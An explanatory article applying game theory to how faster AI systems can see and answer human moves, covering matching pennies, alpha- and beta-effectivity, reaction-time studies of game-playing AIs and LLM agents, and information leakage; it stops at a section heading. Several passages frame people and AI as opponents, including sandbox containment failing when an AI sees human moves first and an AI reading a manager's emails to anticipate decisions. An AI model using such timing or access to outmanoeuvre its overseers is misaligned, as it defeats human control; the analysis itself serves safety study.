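# How greater speed lets AI systems move second against humans

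## What does it mean to move first, second or at the same time?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what more than one party does. It distinguishes simultaneous games, in which each party chooses without knowing the other's choice, from sequential games, in which one party chooses and the other sees that choice before replying. The distinction matters for AI because AI systems can observe, decide and act much faster than people. When a person and an AI system seem to act at the same moment, the AI system may have had time to see the person's move and answer it. Traders face this situation, as do people who defend computer networks or want to keep the power to switch an AI system off.

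### Simultaneity is about information

Game theorists call two moves simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. Suppose two firms bid for a building contract. One seals its bid on Monday, the other on Tuesday, and the owner opens both envelopes on Friday. The bids count as simultaneous because neither firm knew the other's price when it set its own. If the Tuesday firm had secretly read the Monday bid before setting its price, it would have moved second, even though the dates were the same. In the board game Diplomacy, players likewise write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so it doesn't matter who finishes writing first.

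Two moves can also fall within the same second, and look simultaneous to people watching, when one is a reply to the other. Their order depends only on whether the party making the later move had already seen the earlier one. Moves are simultaneous when each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times.

A party moves second when it chooses after seeing the other side's actual move and the other side can no longer change that move in time. A firm that sees a rival's sealed bid, for example, gains little if the rival can still replace it. Game theorists call the party whose choice is fixed and seen first the leader, and the party that responds the follower. Despite the name, the leader is often in the weaker position.

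### Matching pennies, played three ways

Game theorists describe a situation like this by listing the players, the actions open to each, and the outcome of each combination of actions. These rules are called a game form, and adding each player's preferences turns them into a game. *Logic for Social Software* (Pauly, 2001) separates the two, which is useful because we can then ask what a player can bring about before asking what that player wants.

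Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which the order of moves decides who wins. A human and an AI system each put down a penny, heads or tails up. If the faces match, the human takes the AI system's penny. If they differ, the AI system takes the human's. Each cell below gives the human's gain, followed by the AI system's.

| | AI system: heads | AI system: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
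| **Human: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In every cell, one player's gain equals the other's loss, so the players have nothing to bargain over.

Suppose first that neither player sees the other's coin. If the human shows heads, they win against heads and lose against tails, and if they show tails, the opposite happens. Each of the AI system's choices also wins against one of the human's choices and loses against the other. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (Le Roux, Martin-Dorel and Smaus, 2017) uses a two-by-two game with the same structure as an example of a game that is not "determined", meaning that neither player has a choice that wins against everything the other might do.

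If the human goes first, they put a penny on the table in plain view and may not touch it again. The AI system looks at it and then puts down its own. The difference between an action and a strategy now matters. An action is what a player does, here showing heads or showing tails. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action for everything the player might observe before acting. The human observes nothing before choosing, so their only strategies are the two actions. The AI system will see either heads or tails and can respond to each with either one, so it has four strategies.

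| The AI system's plan | If the human shows heads | If the human shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always show heads | Human wins | AI system wins |
| Always show tails | AI system wins | Human wins |
| Copy the human's coin | Human wins | Human wins |
| Reverse the human's coin | AI system wins | AI system wins |

The last plan wins every time. The AI system can still only show heads or tails, but it can now make that choice depend on the human's. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (Kroupa and Teheux, 2014) gives the general rule that when one player chooses after observing the other, that player's strategies are all the functions from the other's possible choices to the available replies. A follower with ten possible replies to each of ten possible moves therefore has ten billion (10^10) plans, while the leader still has ten.

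If the AI system goes first instead, the human looks at its penny, copies it, and wins every time. This is true however clever either player is, so a child who can see the coin beats a superhuman opponent who has already put it down. In matching pennies the advantage comes from moving second, though in some other games a player does better by moving first.

### Two kinds of power

The answer is obvious in matching pennies, but most situations are larger, and for those it helps to define exactly what a player can bring about. Game theorists have two such definitions. In both, *A* is the set of the human's actions, *B* is the set of the AI system's actions, *o(a, b)* is the outcome when the human does *a* and the AI system does *b*, and *X* is the set of outcomes the human wants to secure.

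The human is alpha-effective for *X* if there is an action such that, for every reply, the outcome lies in *X*:

∃*a* ∈ *A* ∀*b* ∈ *B*: *o(a, b)* ∈ *X*

The human is beta-effective for *X* if, for every action of the AI system, there is a reply that puts the outcome in *X*:

∀*b* ∈ *B* ∃*a* ∈ *A*: *o(a, b)* ∈ *X*

The two lines differ only in the order of their symbols. In the first, the human must find one action that works whatever the AI system does, while in the second, the human can choose a different action for each thing the AI system does.

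*Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) illustrates the alpha notion with two AI-driven robots that send commands to a warehouse gate at the same time. The senior robot can order the gate open, order it closed, or delegate the decision to the junior one. The senior robot is alpha-effective for both an open gate and a closed gate, because it can order either outcome and get it whatever the junior robot sends. The junior robot is alpha-effective for neither, because its command counts only when the senior robot delegates.

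Alpha-effectivity implies beta-effectivity, because if some action *a* works against every *b*, the human can answer any *b* with that same *a*. The converse is false, as matching pennies shows. Let *X* be the set of outcomes in which the coins match. The human can match whichever face the AI system shows, so the human is beta-effective for *X*. But heads fails against tails and tails fails against heads, so no single action guarantees a match, and the human is not alpha-effective for *X*. Likewise, the AI system is beta-effective but not alpha-effective for a mismatch.

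Pauly gives a less symmetrical example with three players. Whatever the other two choose, the second player has an action that brings about a certain outcome, but no single action works in every case. Pauly's table shows that the right action depends only on the first player's choice, not the third's. So a player can benefit from seeing only some of the others' choices, as long as it sees the ones its reply depends on.

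A player who is beta-effective for *X* when moves are simultaneous becomes alpha-effective for *X* when allowed to move second. Suppose the human is beta-effective for *X* in the version where nobody sees anything. Then for each *b* the human has at least one answer that secures *X*. A list with one such answer for each *b* is a strategy in the sense above, a plan for every observation. A human who moves second can follow that plan and secure *X* whatever the AI system does. The rules already allowed each of these answers, and moving second adds only the information needed to choose the right one.

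Both notions are worst-case, because they count only what a player can secure against every possible choice by the other side, even a purely spiteful one. Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and Pessimistic Approaches for Cooperative Games*, object to valuing what a group can earn this way, and instead assume that outsiders pursue their own benefit. That seems the better assumption for a queue or a shared river. In matching pennies the two assumptions give the same result, because the AI system's gain is the human's loss. How closely real dealings between people and AI systems resemble matching pennies is an open question, but a worst-case guarantee holds whatever the answer.

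### Where the distinction comes from

Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, defined and named alpha- and beta-effectiveness while studying what groups of cooperating players can assure their members. Aumann credited the basic ideas to joint work with Bezalel Peleg, and they had already announced most of the results in Aumann and Peleg (1960), *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*. Aumann found alpha more straightforward at first sight but suspected that beta might be more significant, because beta, unlike alpha, identifies the stable results when the same players repeat the same game without end.

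Aumann's version differs from the one above because he let players choose at random with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, and judged the results by their average. Alpha and beta then coincide in every two-player game, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, so Aumann needed three players to make them differ. In matching pennies, a player who tosses the coin fairly breaks even on average, and neither player can guarantee a better average. Alpha and beta differ in this game only if the players pick definite actions and want a sure result.

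Moving second can still matter a lot between two players. In Aumann's beta test, the player who replies knows the odds with which the other side will choose but not the choice itself, whereas a follower in the sense used above knows the choice. If the human chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair penny, knowing that the penny is fair doesn't help the other player, but seeing how it landed lets that player win it.

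Later writers moved the question from average payoffs to outcomes. *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (Moulin and Peleg, 1982) studied committees using an effectivity function, which records, for each group of members and each set of outcomes, whether the group can force the final outcome into that set. Computer scientists then adopted the idea. *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) proposed a formal language for statements about such powers, which became known as Coalition Logic. Its characteristic formula, [*C*]φ, takes the alpha reading, in which "there is" comes before "for every". The formula is true when there is a joint strategy for the group *C* that makes φ true for every choice the others could make.

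Whether a game is modelled with simultaneous or sequential moves matters when Coalition Logic is used to check an AI system. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) defines a group as fully unable with respect to a statement if it can force neither the statement nor its negation. The paper suggests this as a formal test for containment, in which a good sandbox would leave an AI system fully unable to determine the variables that matter for safety. Its example is matching pennies, where neither player alone can force a match or a mismatch, though the two together can produce either. This holds only if neither player sees the other's coin before choosing. If the AI system sees the human's coin first, it can force a match by copying it or a mismatch by choosing the opposite side, so it gains full control without gaining any new actions. Coalition Logic gives the right answer for whichever version of the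 game it is applied to, but an engineer might model the version in which neither player sees the other's coin when the AI system can in fact see the human's.

*Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) describes a similar effect in an example without machines. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt, and each has the right to choose which to wear. If they dress without seeing each other, neither can make sure that the colours match. If the second person dresses after seeing the first, she can ensure a match by wearing the same colour. Both can still choose either shirt, but Peleg's formal test rejects the sequential procedure as a faithful representation of the original rights because it gives the second person a power that those rights did not include.

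In Peleg's example, somebody decides that one person will dress before the other. With a human and an AI system, perhaps nobody has to decide who goes first. Suppose the rules of matching pennies say only that both coins must be on the table within ten seconds, and that the winner then collects. Two people who cover their coins with their hands until time is up are playing the version in which neither sees the other's move. Now suppose one person's coin is uncovered for the last half second, when that person no longer has time to change it. A human opponent probably couldn't respond in time, but a machine might see the coin and change its own. A difference in speed may therefore change which version of the game the two sides are playing, even though the rules and payoffs stay the same.

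## How does being faster turn a simultaneous move into a reply?

In the ten-second version of matching pennies, a few durations determine whether an opponent has time to respond to an uncovered coin, and a timeline can show them.

### The timeline of one exchange

The AI system can first see the human's move at time *v*, and the human can no longer change that move from a later time *c*. After the settlement time *s*, which is ten seconds in this game, neither side can change the outcome. Each side's reaction delay is the time from when it can first see the other's move to when its own reply has taken effect. This delay is *a* for the AI system and *h* for the human.

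The AI system moves second if two conditions hold. Its answer must take effect before settlement:

*v* + *a* ≤ *s*

The human must also be unable to answer back before settlement. If the AI system's answer becomes visible as it takes effect, the human's earliest reply lands at *v* + *a* + *h*, so the human is too slow when

*v* + *a* + *h* > *s*

Even a very quick human cannot respond once *c* has passed if the rules allow no other move, as in the version of the game where nobody may touch a coin after it is on the table.

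Suppose a person needs 600 milliseconds (ms) to see a coin, decide, and turn over their own, while a machine needs 100 ms. With 500 ms left before the deadline, the machine has time to respond to the person's coin, but the person doesn't have time to respond to the machine's. Two people with 500 ms left are playing simultaneously, because neither has time to respond to the other. The same is true of the person and the machine with 50 ms left.

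If more than 700 ms remain, the person can respond to the machine's move, the machine can respond in turn, and so on until time runs out. If both turn their coins as fast as they can, each cycle lasts 700 ms, and the machine has made the latest move for 600 of those. A deadline at a random point therefore gives the machine the last move six times in seven. In general its share is *h*/(*a* + *h*), which is one half for equally fast players and approaches one as *a* shrinks.

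A machine that knows the deadline can do better still by waiting until 100 ms before the end, then looking at the person's coin and responding once. The person can avoid this only by changing their coin within that last tenth of a second, without seeing the machine's response, which makes the move simultaneous again.

Thinking is only one part of a reaction delay. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, also had to wait between observations. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the game runs at 30 frames per second and the system looked only at every fourth frame, so it might not see a surprising event right away. The game then ran for four more frames while the neural network computed its action. The system responded 167 to 267 ms after the event. The paper puts human reaction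 time at 250 ms in controlled tests and says it is probably longer in a real game.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the time from observation to applied action the "action age". In one of the paper's games of Snake, a left turn was safe when the AI model looked at the board. But the model's response took 824 ms and the snake moved every 667 ms, so the turn came one step late and killed the snake.

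The quality of a decision can be irrelevant if it arrives after the settlement time. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, simulated a conveyor belt on which a controller had 400 ms to decide where each part should go. On such a belt, a part reaches the fork whether or not a decision has arrived. Once delays passed the deadline, good decision-makers did no better than bad ones.

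### The rock-paper-scissors robot

*High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes a robot built at the University of Tokyo that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. A camera captures the person's hand every 2 ms. Software converts the image to black and white, finds the fingertips, and counts how often the colour changes along a line just behind them. It uses that count to determine whether the hand is forming rock, paper or scissors. A mechanical hand that can close its joints through 180 degrees in a tenth of a second then forms the winning shape.

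In video shot at 3,000 frames per second, the person took about 60 ms to form a shape. The robot's hand started moving about 30 ms after the person's did and finished within another 30 ms, so the two hands were ready at almost the same time. The robot must have picked its answer while the person's fingers were still moving.

Both conditions hold comfortably. The robot's answer is complete by about 60 ms, when the players compare hands. If a person noticed the robot's hand starting to move at 30 ms and reacted in the usual 250 ms, they would respond at about 280 ms, well after the throw had ended. The person probably won't notice the robot's lag either. Katsuki and colleagues put human visual recognition at about 30 frames per second, or one frame every 33 ms, which is about as long as the lag. DC Expo, a Japanese exhibition that presented the robot, likewise said the two motions look simultaneous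 to a human.

The robot can finish before the person does, depending on when the camera recognises the shape. It still moves second, because it chooses after seeing what the person's hand is doing. As in matching pennies, the follower needs no skill, because one plan (paper against rock, scissors against paper, rock against scissors) wins every time. Katsuki and colleagues give no tally of games to support the "100% winning rate" in their subtitle, but that rate follows from the timing as long as the camera reads the hand correctly.

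### Prediction and access

Even without greater speed, an AI system might know the human's move before choosing its own, either by predicting the move before it becomes visible or by having access to the human's plans or messages.

A program that has analyzed a player's last thousand throws might predict rock and choose paper before the hand moves. It needs no fast camera, but its success depends on how predictable the player is. A player who chooses by rolling a die limits it to one win in three. Rolling a die doesn't help against the Tokyo robot, because the robot sees the player's move before choosing its own.

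Prediction can partly make up for lost speed. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) trained AI agents to play the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee and delayed each action so that the agents reacted about as slowly as people. A delayed agent has to choose an action without knowing what state the game will be in when that action takes effect. The researchers therefore gave some agents a learned model that estimated this future state by starting from the latest visible state and stepping through the actions already queued.

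The agents played Professor Pro, the top player in the UK and 41st in the world. With a delay of about 200 ms, the agent without a predictive model lost all six games, while an agent with one won three and lost five. At a slightly longer delay, the predictive agent won two and lost five. These are very few games, but extra training can't explain the improvement at 200 ms, because the predictive agent had trained for three days and the other for seven.

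An AI system with access to a manager's messages might read an email to a colleague and learn what the manager intends to do hours before anything happens. Even a slow system could then prepare an answer, so slowing it down by a second or two would not remove this advantage. But the manager can still change the plan, so knowing it is a weaker advantage than seeing a move that can't be taken back.

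Researchers who build game-playing AI take care to block this kind of access. In Dota 2, each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. OpenAI Five read the game through an interface that could not query the hidden parts. Berner and colleagues note that this kept the system from accidentally cheating.

### What happened when researchers slowed game-playing AI

Between 2017 and 2019, several teams built AI systems that beat strong human players at real-time video games. Critics objected that the systems were winning because they reacted faster, and the teams tried adding delays. Their results give some idea of how much the speed helped.

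Faster reactions were a large advantage in fighting games. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents that reacted in two frames, or 33 ms, while people took more than 200 ms. Agents with an added delay of two or four frames were still fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames, or 100 to 167 ms. Firoiu and colleagues also tested delays of up to 333 ms in six older Atari games. Scores fell significantly in five, and the results in Ms. Pac-Man were mixed.

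Delay makes learning much harder for a system because it has to take into account every action it has chosen that hasn't happened yet. With |*A*| possible actions and a delay of *d* steps, the number of situations it might face grows by a factor of |*A*|^*d*. For example, ten actions and a delay of five steps multiply that number by 100,000.

Speed mattered less in Capture the Flag, a team game in which players "tag" opponents to send them back to their starting point. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents at DeepMind to play it. By one measure, the agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 ms, against 559 ms for people. Their tags were also more accurate, at 80% against 48%. When the researchers reduced that accuracy to roughly human levels, the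 agents won less often, but still more often than people. DeepMind's *Capture the Flag* describes a further test in which the team trained agents that saw everything 267 ms late, and strong human players still beat them only 21% of the time.

In 2018, OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's reaction time from 80 ms to 200 ms and saw no evidence that the system played differently. OpenAI (2018) then reported that the system had won a best-of-three match against players in the top 0.05%. Later that August, it lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team, and then both of its games at The International, the main annual tournament. In April 2019, with an average delay of 217 ms, it beat the world champions 2–0. Its reactions were about as fast in the defeats as in this victory, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, presumably the extra months of training.

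The evidence from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, is more disputed. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the system reacted after 350 ms on average, took fewer actions per minute than either of the two professionals it faced, and beat each of them 5–0. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster reactions or clicking.

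Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined recordings of the games and came to a different view. AlphaStar seemed to concentrate its actions in battles. In each of its wins against MaNa, the stronger of the two professionals, it reached nearly 500 actions per minute or more for five seconds of combat. Korzekwa found no case of a person clearly exceeding 400 to 450 during a fight. Professionals sometimes exceed 600, but much of that is repeated keystrokes outside combat. AlphaStar could also see some moves sooner than a person could, because it saw everything in view of its units at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map.

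Korzekwa's point seems right, and it shows that reaction delay is only part of speed. A player whose first answer takes 350 ms can still overwhelm an opponent by answering many moves at once. DeepMind later tightened the limits. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave AlphaStar a camera and allowed it at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It waited an average of 370 ms between looks at the game, then needed about 110 ms to process what it saw. It still ranked above 99.8% of human players. Versions trained with stricter limits on actions performed worse, as did versions with looser limits, possibly because the looser limits led the system to concentrate on fine control of units at the expense of strategy.

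The difference between the games probably comes from how long their outcomes take to settle. Some attacks in Super Smash Bros. take effect on the very next frame, and a match consists of many exchanges that each settle in a fraction of a second. A player who can respond within each exchange has a large advantage. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five chose about 20,000 actions, and a team that loses one exchange has time to recover.

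### How fast are AI agents and people now?

Most AI agents in 2026 run on large language models, which are much slower per action than the game-playing systems of 2018. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve leading models on 50 tasks in games and on simulated websites that kept changing while the models worked. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best agent.

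On the websites, the result was reversed. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed 52.2% of the tasks, such as winning a live auction within a spending limit, while people completed 7.3%. Tang and colleagues think people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules, while the models took in detailed instructions quickly. This matters for the timeline because the 250 ms a person takes to react to a flash of light is a poor guide to how long they take to understand and answer a complicated move.

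Pan and colleagues compared large language models with small "decision models", which pick from a list of options without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6.1-sol, a large model, took about 19 seconds per response, while every decision model took less than one. When the games paused to wait for an answer, GPT-6.1-sol did better than a decision model called Jev in five of six games. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51. Coding agents take longer to finish a whole task, with median times between 5 and 17 minutes in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026).

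| Who or what is acting | Interval measured | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small learned game controller | One decision | About 2 ms | Shin and colleagues |
| Person in a controlled test | Reaction to something seen | About 250 ms | Berner and colleagues |
| Small decision models | One response | 0.25–0.87 s | Pan and colleagues |
| Person playing a game | Between actions | 0.87 s | Tang and colleagues |
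| Leading AI agents playing the same games | Between actions | 2.9–11.1 s | Tang and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1-sol | One response | About 19 s | Pan and colleagues |
| Coding agents | A whole task | 5–17 min | *MUSE-Autoskill* |

Specialised programs can be faster than anything in the table, and those of trading firms compete in microseconds. An organisation, however, is often far slower than any of the people in it, so an agent that loses to a person at Snake might still move second against that person's employer. A company may need hours to find the right manager, explain the problem and get a decision, or days if its board has to meet. An agent that acts every 11.1 seconds takes more than 300 actions in an hour and nearly 7,800 in a day. A coding agent that needs 17 minutes per task can finish about 85 tasks, one after another, while a company spends a day deciding.

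An AI system can also do its slow thinking in advance. In *The World Won't Wait*, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures between games, tested corrections while the game was paused, and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. Jev then played alone at its usual speed, and its average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19. The instructions resemble the follower's plan described for matching pennies, which already has an answer for each possible observation. Working out the plan may take hours, but only the time spent looking up an answer adds to the reaction delay.

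Another approach is to run slow and fast reasoning at the same time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduced AgileThinker, which does this and consistently outperformed agents that used only one kind of reasoning as tasks became harder and time shorter.

### Where AI systems are too slow

Long deliberation is the most obvious limit on this speed advantage. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks when the world paused while it reasoned and 14% when it didn't. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 70% and 24%. Asking for more reasoning helped all six models they compared when the world paused, but had mixed effects under time pressure. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), if an agent hasn't finished reasoning by the end of an interval, the environment moves on as though the agent had done nothing.

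Faster computers would help, but perhaps less than one might expect. Tang and colleagues also ran a version in which the delay between a model's observation and its action depended only on how much text it wrote, not on the speed of the hardware. Each simulated second allowed 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so 640 tokens of reasoning took ten seconds. Claude Opus 5 completed only 30% of tasks under this rule and Gemini 3.8 Flash 34%, less than half of what they managed when the simulation paused until they acted. Part of the problem seems to be that the models think for too long, or choose actions that are out of date by the time they take effect.

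Prediction also takes time. When Firoiu and colleagues increased the delay to about 300 ms and had the model predict that far ahead, the agent could no longer keep up with the game.

Physical processes set another limit, because a reaction delay lasts until the response takes effect. The Tokyo robot needed a hand built for speed as well as a fast camera. If a program decides within 2 ms to send a lorry, a person may still have plenty of time to call the driver and turn it back before it arrives. A bank transfer that becomes final in seconds leaves much less time to respond.

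An AI system also can't respond to a move that leaves no visible trace before settlement. Speed doesn't help it against a sealed bid that nobody has opened, or against a decision that people make in a room without microphones and carry out at once. AlphaStar, like human StarCraft players, had to send scouts to discover what its opponents were building.

Even a visible move can go unseen for a while if the system isn't looking. Tang and colleagues tested agents that received at most one screenshot per second. AlphaStar decided in advance when it would next look at the game, sometimes several seconds ahead. Vinyals and colleagues point out that this could make it react late to something unexpected.

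## What can people still guarantee when the AI replies?

Suppose an AI system is fast enough to see a human's move and answer it before settlement, and the human has no time to answer back. The human can still guarantee any result that a single fixed action secures however the AI system replies, but loses any guarantee that depended on the AI system not knowing which action they had chosen.

### What a visible move still secures

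A guarantee based on alpha-effectiveness holds against every possible reply, including the one the AI system would pick after watching what people do, so it holds whether or not the system is watching. For example, a family that moves its jewellery to a bank vault before a holiday doesn't need to hide this from burglars who can't open the vault.

Everything else is now up to the AI system. In the symbols used earlier, the human fails to be alpha-effective for *X* when

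∀*a* ∈ *A* ∃*b* ∈ *B*: *o(a, b)* ∉ *X*

If the human cannot secure a set of outcomes *X*, then for each of the human's actions, the AI system has some reply that keeps the outcome out of *X*. An AI system that moves second can always pick that reply, so for every set of outcomes, either the human can secure it or the AI system can prevent it. When neither side sees the other's move, there are often results that neither side can force or prevent, such as a match or a mismatch in matching pennies.

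How much the human loses when the AI system moves second depends on the human's best fixed action. Suppose the human in matching pennies can also refuse to play, for a fee of a fifth of a penny. When neither side can see the other's choice, the human ignores this option, because tossing a fair coin breaks even on average. When the AI system can see the human's choice before replying, heads and tails each lose a whole penny, so the human's best option is to refuse and lose only a fifth of a penny.

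The same comparison works for any game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If *u(a, b)* is the human's gain, then

max over *a* of min over *b* of *u(a, b)* ≤ *V* ≤ min over *b* of max over *a* of *u(a, b)*

The left side is what the human can guarantee by moving first, *V* is their average gain when neither player sees the other's move and both choose their odds well, and the right side is what the human can guarantee by moving second. In ordinary matching pennies, the three numbers are −1, 0 and +1. With the option to refuse, they are −0.2, 0 and +1. The first number therefore matters most to somebody who expects an AI system to watch them, and they can raise it by finding a better fallback.

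### What the AI system gains by looking

Matching pennies has a value of 0 when neither player sees the other's coin, because each can break even on average by tossing fairly. If the AI system always sees the human's coin before playing its own, it wins a penny every round.

Real sensors make mistakes, so consider the cases in between. Say the AI system reads the human's coin correctly with probability *q*, whichever face is up, and then shows the opposite of what it read. It gains a penny when the reading is right and loses one when it is wrong, so its average gain is

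*q* × (+1) + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1

The human can't reduce the AI system's average payoff below 2*q* − 1 by favouring one face, because the camera reads both equally well. Nor can the AI system earn more than that against a fair toss. After a reading of "heads", the coin is heads with probability *q*, so showing tails earns 2*q* − 1 on average and showing heads earns 1 − 2*q*, which is no better as long as *q* is at least one half. The value of the game to the AI system is therefore exactly 2*q* − 1.

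| Probability of a correct reading (*q*) | AI system's average gain per game | Human's expected loss over 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 pennies |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 50 pennies |
| 1 | 1 | 100 pennies |

A camera reading that is right half the time is useless to the AI system. If the reading is right less than half the time, the system can use it by doing the opposite of what the reading indicates, so a camera that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right.

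The formula also covers an AI system that is only sometimes fast enough. If it sees the coin in time in a fraction *t* of games and guesses in the rest, it is right with probability *q* = *t* + (1 − *t*)/2, so 2*q* − 1 equals *t*. An AI system that sees the coin in time in three games out of ten therefore gains 0.3 pennies per game on average. Slowing the system down helps the human even if it still sees some of the moves. If the human can pay 0.2 pennies to refuse a game, refusing becomes the better choice once *q* passes 0.6.

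### Why the odds can be public and the choice can't

The human can safely reveal that they are tossing a fair coin because of the minimax theorem, which von Neumann published in 1928. It applies to two players with finitely many actions and directly opposed interests. Let *p(a)* be the probability with which the human chooses action *a*, and *r(b)* the probability with which the AI system chooses *b*. Then

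max over *p* of min over *b* of Σ *p(a)* *u(a, b)* = min over *r* of max over *a* of Σ *r(b)* *u(a, b)*

where the first sum runs over the human's actions and the second over the AI system's. On the left, the human announces their odds first and the AI system picks its best reply to them. On the right, the AI system announces its odds and the human replies. The two sides are equal, so it makes no difference who announces first.

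The human has to show heads exactly half the time to leave the AI system nothing to gain on average. If they show heads 60% of the time and the AI system knows it, the AI system can always show tails and gain an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pennies per game.

The theorem gives no protection once the AI system sees the result of the toss, because it applies only when the system replies knowing the other side's odds but not the result.

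An AI system might also learn only part of the choice. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) models this by sorting the leader's actions into groups and letting the follower see only which group contains the chosen action. The follower learns nothing if all the actions are in one group, which makes the game simultaneous, and sees the exact action if each has its own group.

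*Adversarial Leakage in Games* calculates how quickly the human's protection disappears as the opponent learns more about their choice. In the games it studies, the human either achieves a goal or doesn't, and the opponent gets true answers to a few yes-or-no questions about what the human actually chose. One example amounts to hide-and-seek. The human hides in one of 100 rooms at random and the AI system may search one room, so the human escapes 99% of the time. If the AI system gets one answer, it can split the rooms into two groups, pick one room in each, and ask which group the human is in. It then searches the room it picked in that group, so it catches the human in two rooms out of 100. Each further answer doubles that number, so after six answers the human escapes 36% of the time. After seven, the human never escapes, because seven answers can distinguish 128 rooms.

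A similar result holds for all games of this kind. Suppose the human's best choice of odds gives them a probability *w* of success. The AI system has some action that limits the human's chance to at most *w*, and it asks whether that action would defeat the human's actual choice. If so, it plays that action and wins. If not, some action limits the human's chance to at most *w* among the remaining choices, and it plays that one. The human now succeeds only if neither action defeats their choice, which has a probability of at most *w*². Each additional answer squares the limit. Someone who starts with a 90% chance of success has at most 81% after one answer, 66% after two and 43% after three.

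These figures assume that the AI system knows the human's odds when it chooses its questions. Alon and colleagues also studied the reverse case, in which the human knows the questions before choosing their odds. In some large games, the human then loses almost nothing until the number of answers approaches a threshold, and loses everything slightly beyond it. So the odds can safely be public when nothing else leaks, but hiding them helps when something does. People also benefit from knowing what the AI system can observe.

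### When the order doesn't matter

In some games, an AI system gains nothing by moving second. Suppose a door opens only if the human and the AI system both turn their keys. Either of them can keep the door shut, but neither can open it alone. If the AI system sees the human turn their key, it can refuse to turn its own, but it could have done that without seeing the human's move. If it sees the human leave the key alone, it cannot open the door.

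Wang calls the general property alpha-duality. With two players, it means that one player can force a result exactly when the other can't force the opposite. Game theorists call such games determined. Matching pennies is not one of them. Speed is useless in determined games. Suppose the AI system could force some result by moving second. Then the human has no fixed action that prevents it. By alpha-duality, the AI system must have a single action that forces the result without seeing the human's action first.

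In many real contests, such as a chase between two aircraft, both sides steer continuously rather than making separate moves. Mathematicians call these differential games. The state *x* changes at a rate *f(x, y, z)*, where *y* is one side's control setting at that instant and *z* is the other's. In the usual definition, one player can respond to the other's past and present settings but not to future ones. *Differential Hybrid Games* (Platzer, 2015) describes access to the present setting as a "slight edge". It is the smallest possible advantage in reaction time, and whether it helps depends on a condition named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs.

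Let λ be an arrow that gives the value, to the player who controls *y*, of a small movement in each direction. Isaacs' condition requires that, for every state and every λ,

max over *y* of min over *z* of *f(x, y, z)* · λ = min over *z* of max over *y* of *f(x, y, z)* · λ

Platzer shows that if the order in which the two sides set their controls doesn't matter at any instant, it doesn't matter in the game as a whole either.

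One of Platzer's examples, an airship in turbulent wind, satisfies the condition. The pilot must point the propeller before knowing what the next gust will do. The airship's velocity is

*x*′ = *w* + ¾*y* + ½*z*

where *w* is the steady wind, *y* is the direction of the propeller and *z* is the direction of the gust, both arrows of length at most one. The two effects simply add up. The pilot does best by pointing along λ whatever the gust does, and the worst gust blows the opposite way whatever the pilot does. In either order the result is *w* · λ + ¼|λ|, so seeing the gust at that instant wouldn't help the pilot, and seeing the propeller doesn't make the gust any worse.

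Li and Li (2015), in *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition*, give an example where the condition fails. Suppose a human and an AI system each have a dial that runs from −1 to 1, and the payoff to the human at each instant is the squared distance between the two settings. The human wants the dials apart, and the AI system wants them together. If the AI system can see the human's dial, it copies the setting and the human gets 0. If it can't, the human can switch at random between −1 and 1. The AI system then does best by staying at 0, and the human earns 1 per second. The difference is just as large when the AI system's speed advantage is tiny.

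If the goals are swapped, a human who wants the dials together can set theirs to 0, and an AI system that wants them apart can then earn at most 1 per second. It can earn that much without seeing the human's dial, by jumping at random. So speed helps an AI system a great deal in this game when it is trying to match the human, but not at all when it is trying to differ.

In games that satisfy Isaacs' condition, the disadvantage from a delay shrinks towards zero as the delay does, while in other games it may not. A long delay can still be dangerous when the condition holds. A pilot who notices a mountain a minute late may hit it even though the forces add together, and Platzer's airship is safe only if the pilot learns of each obstacle at a sufficient distance.

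### An AI system that optimises against a fixed plan

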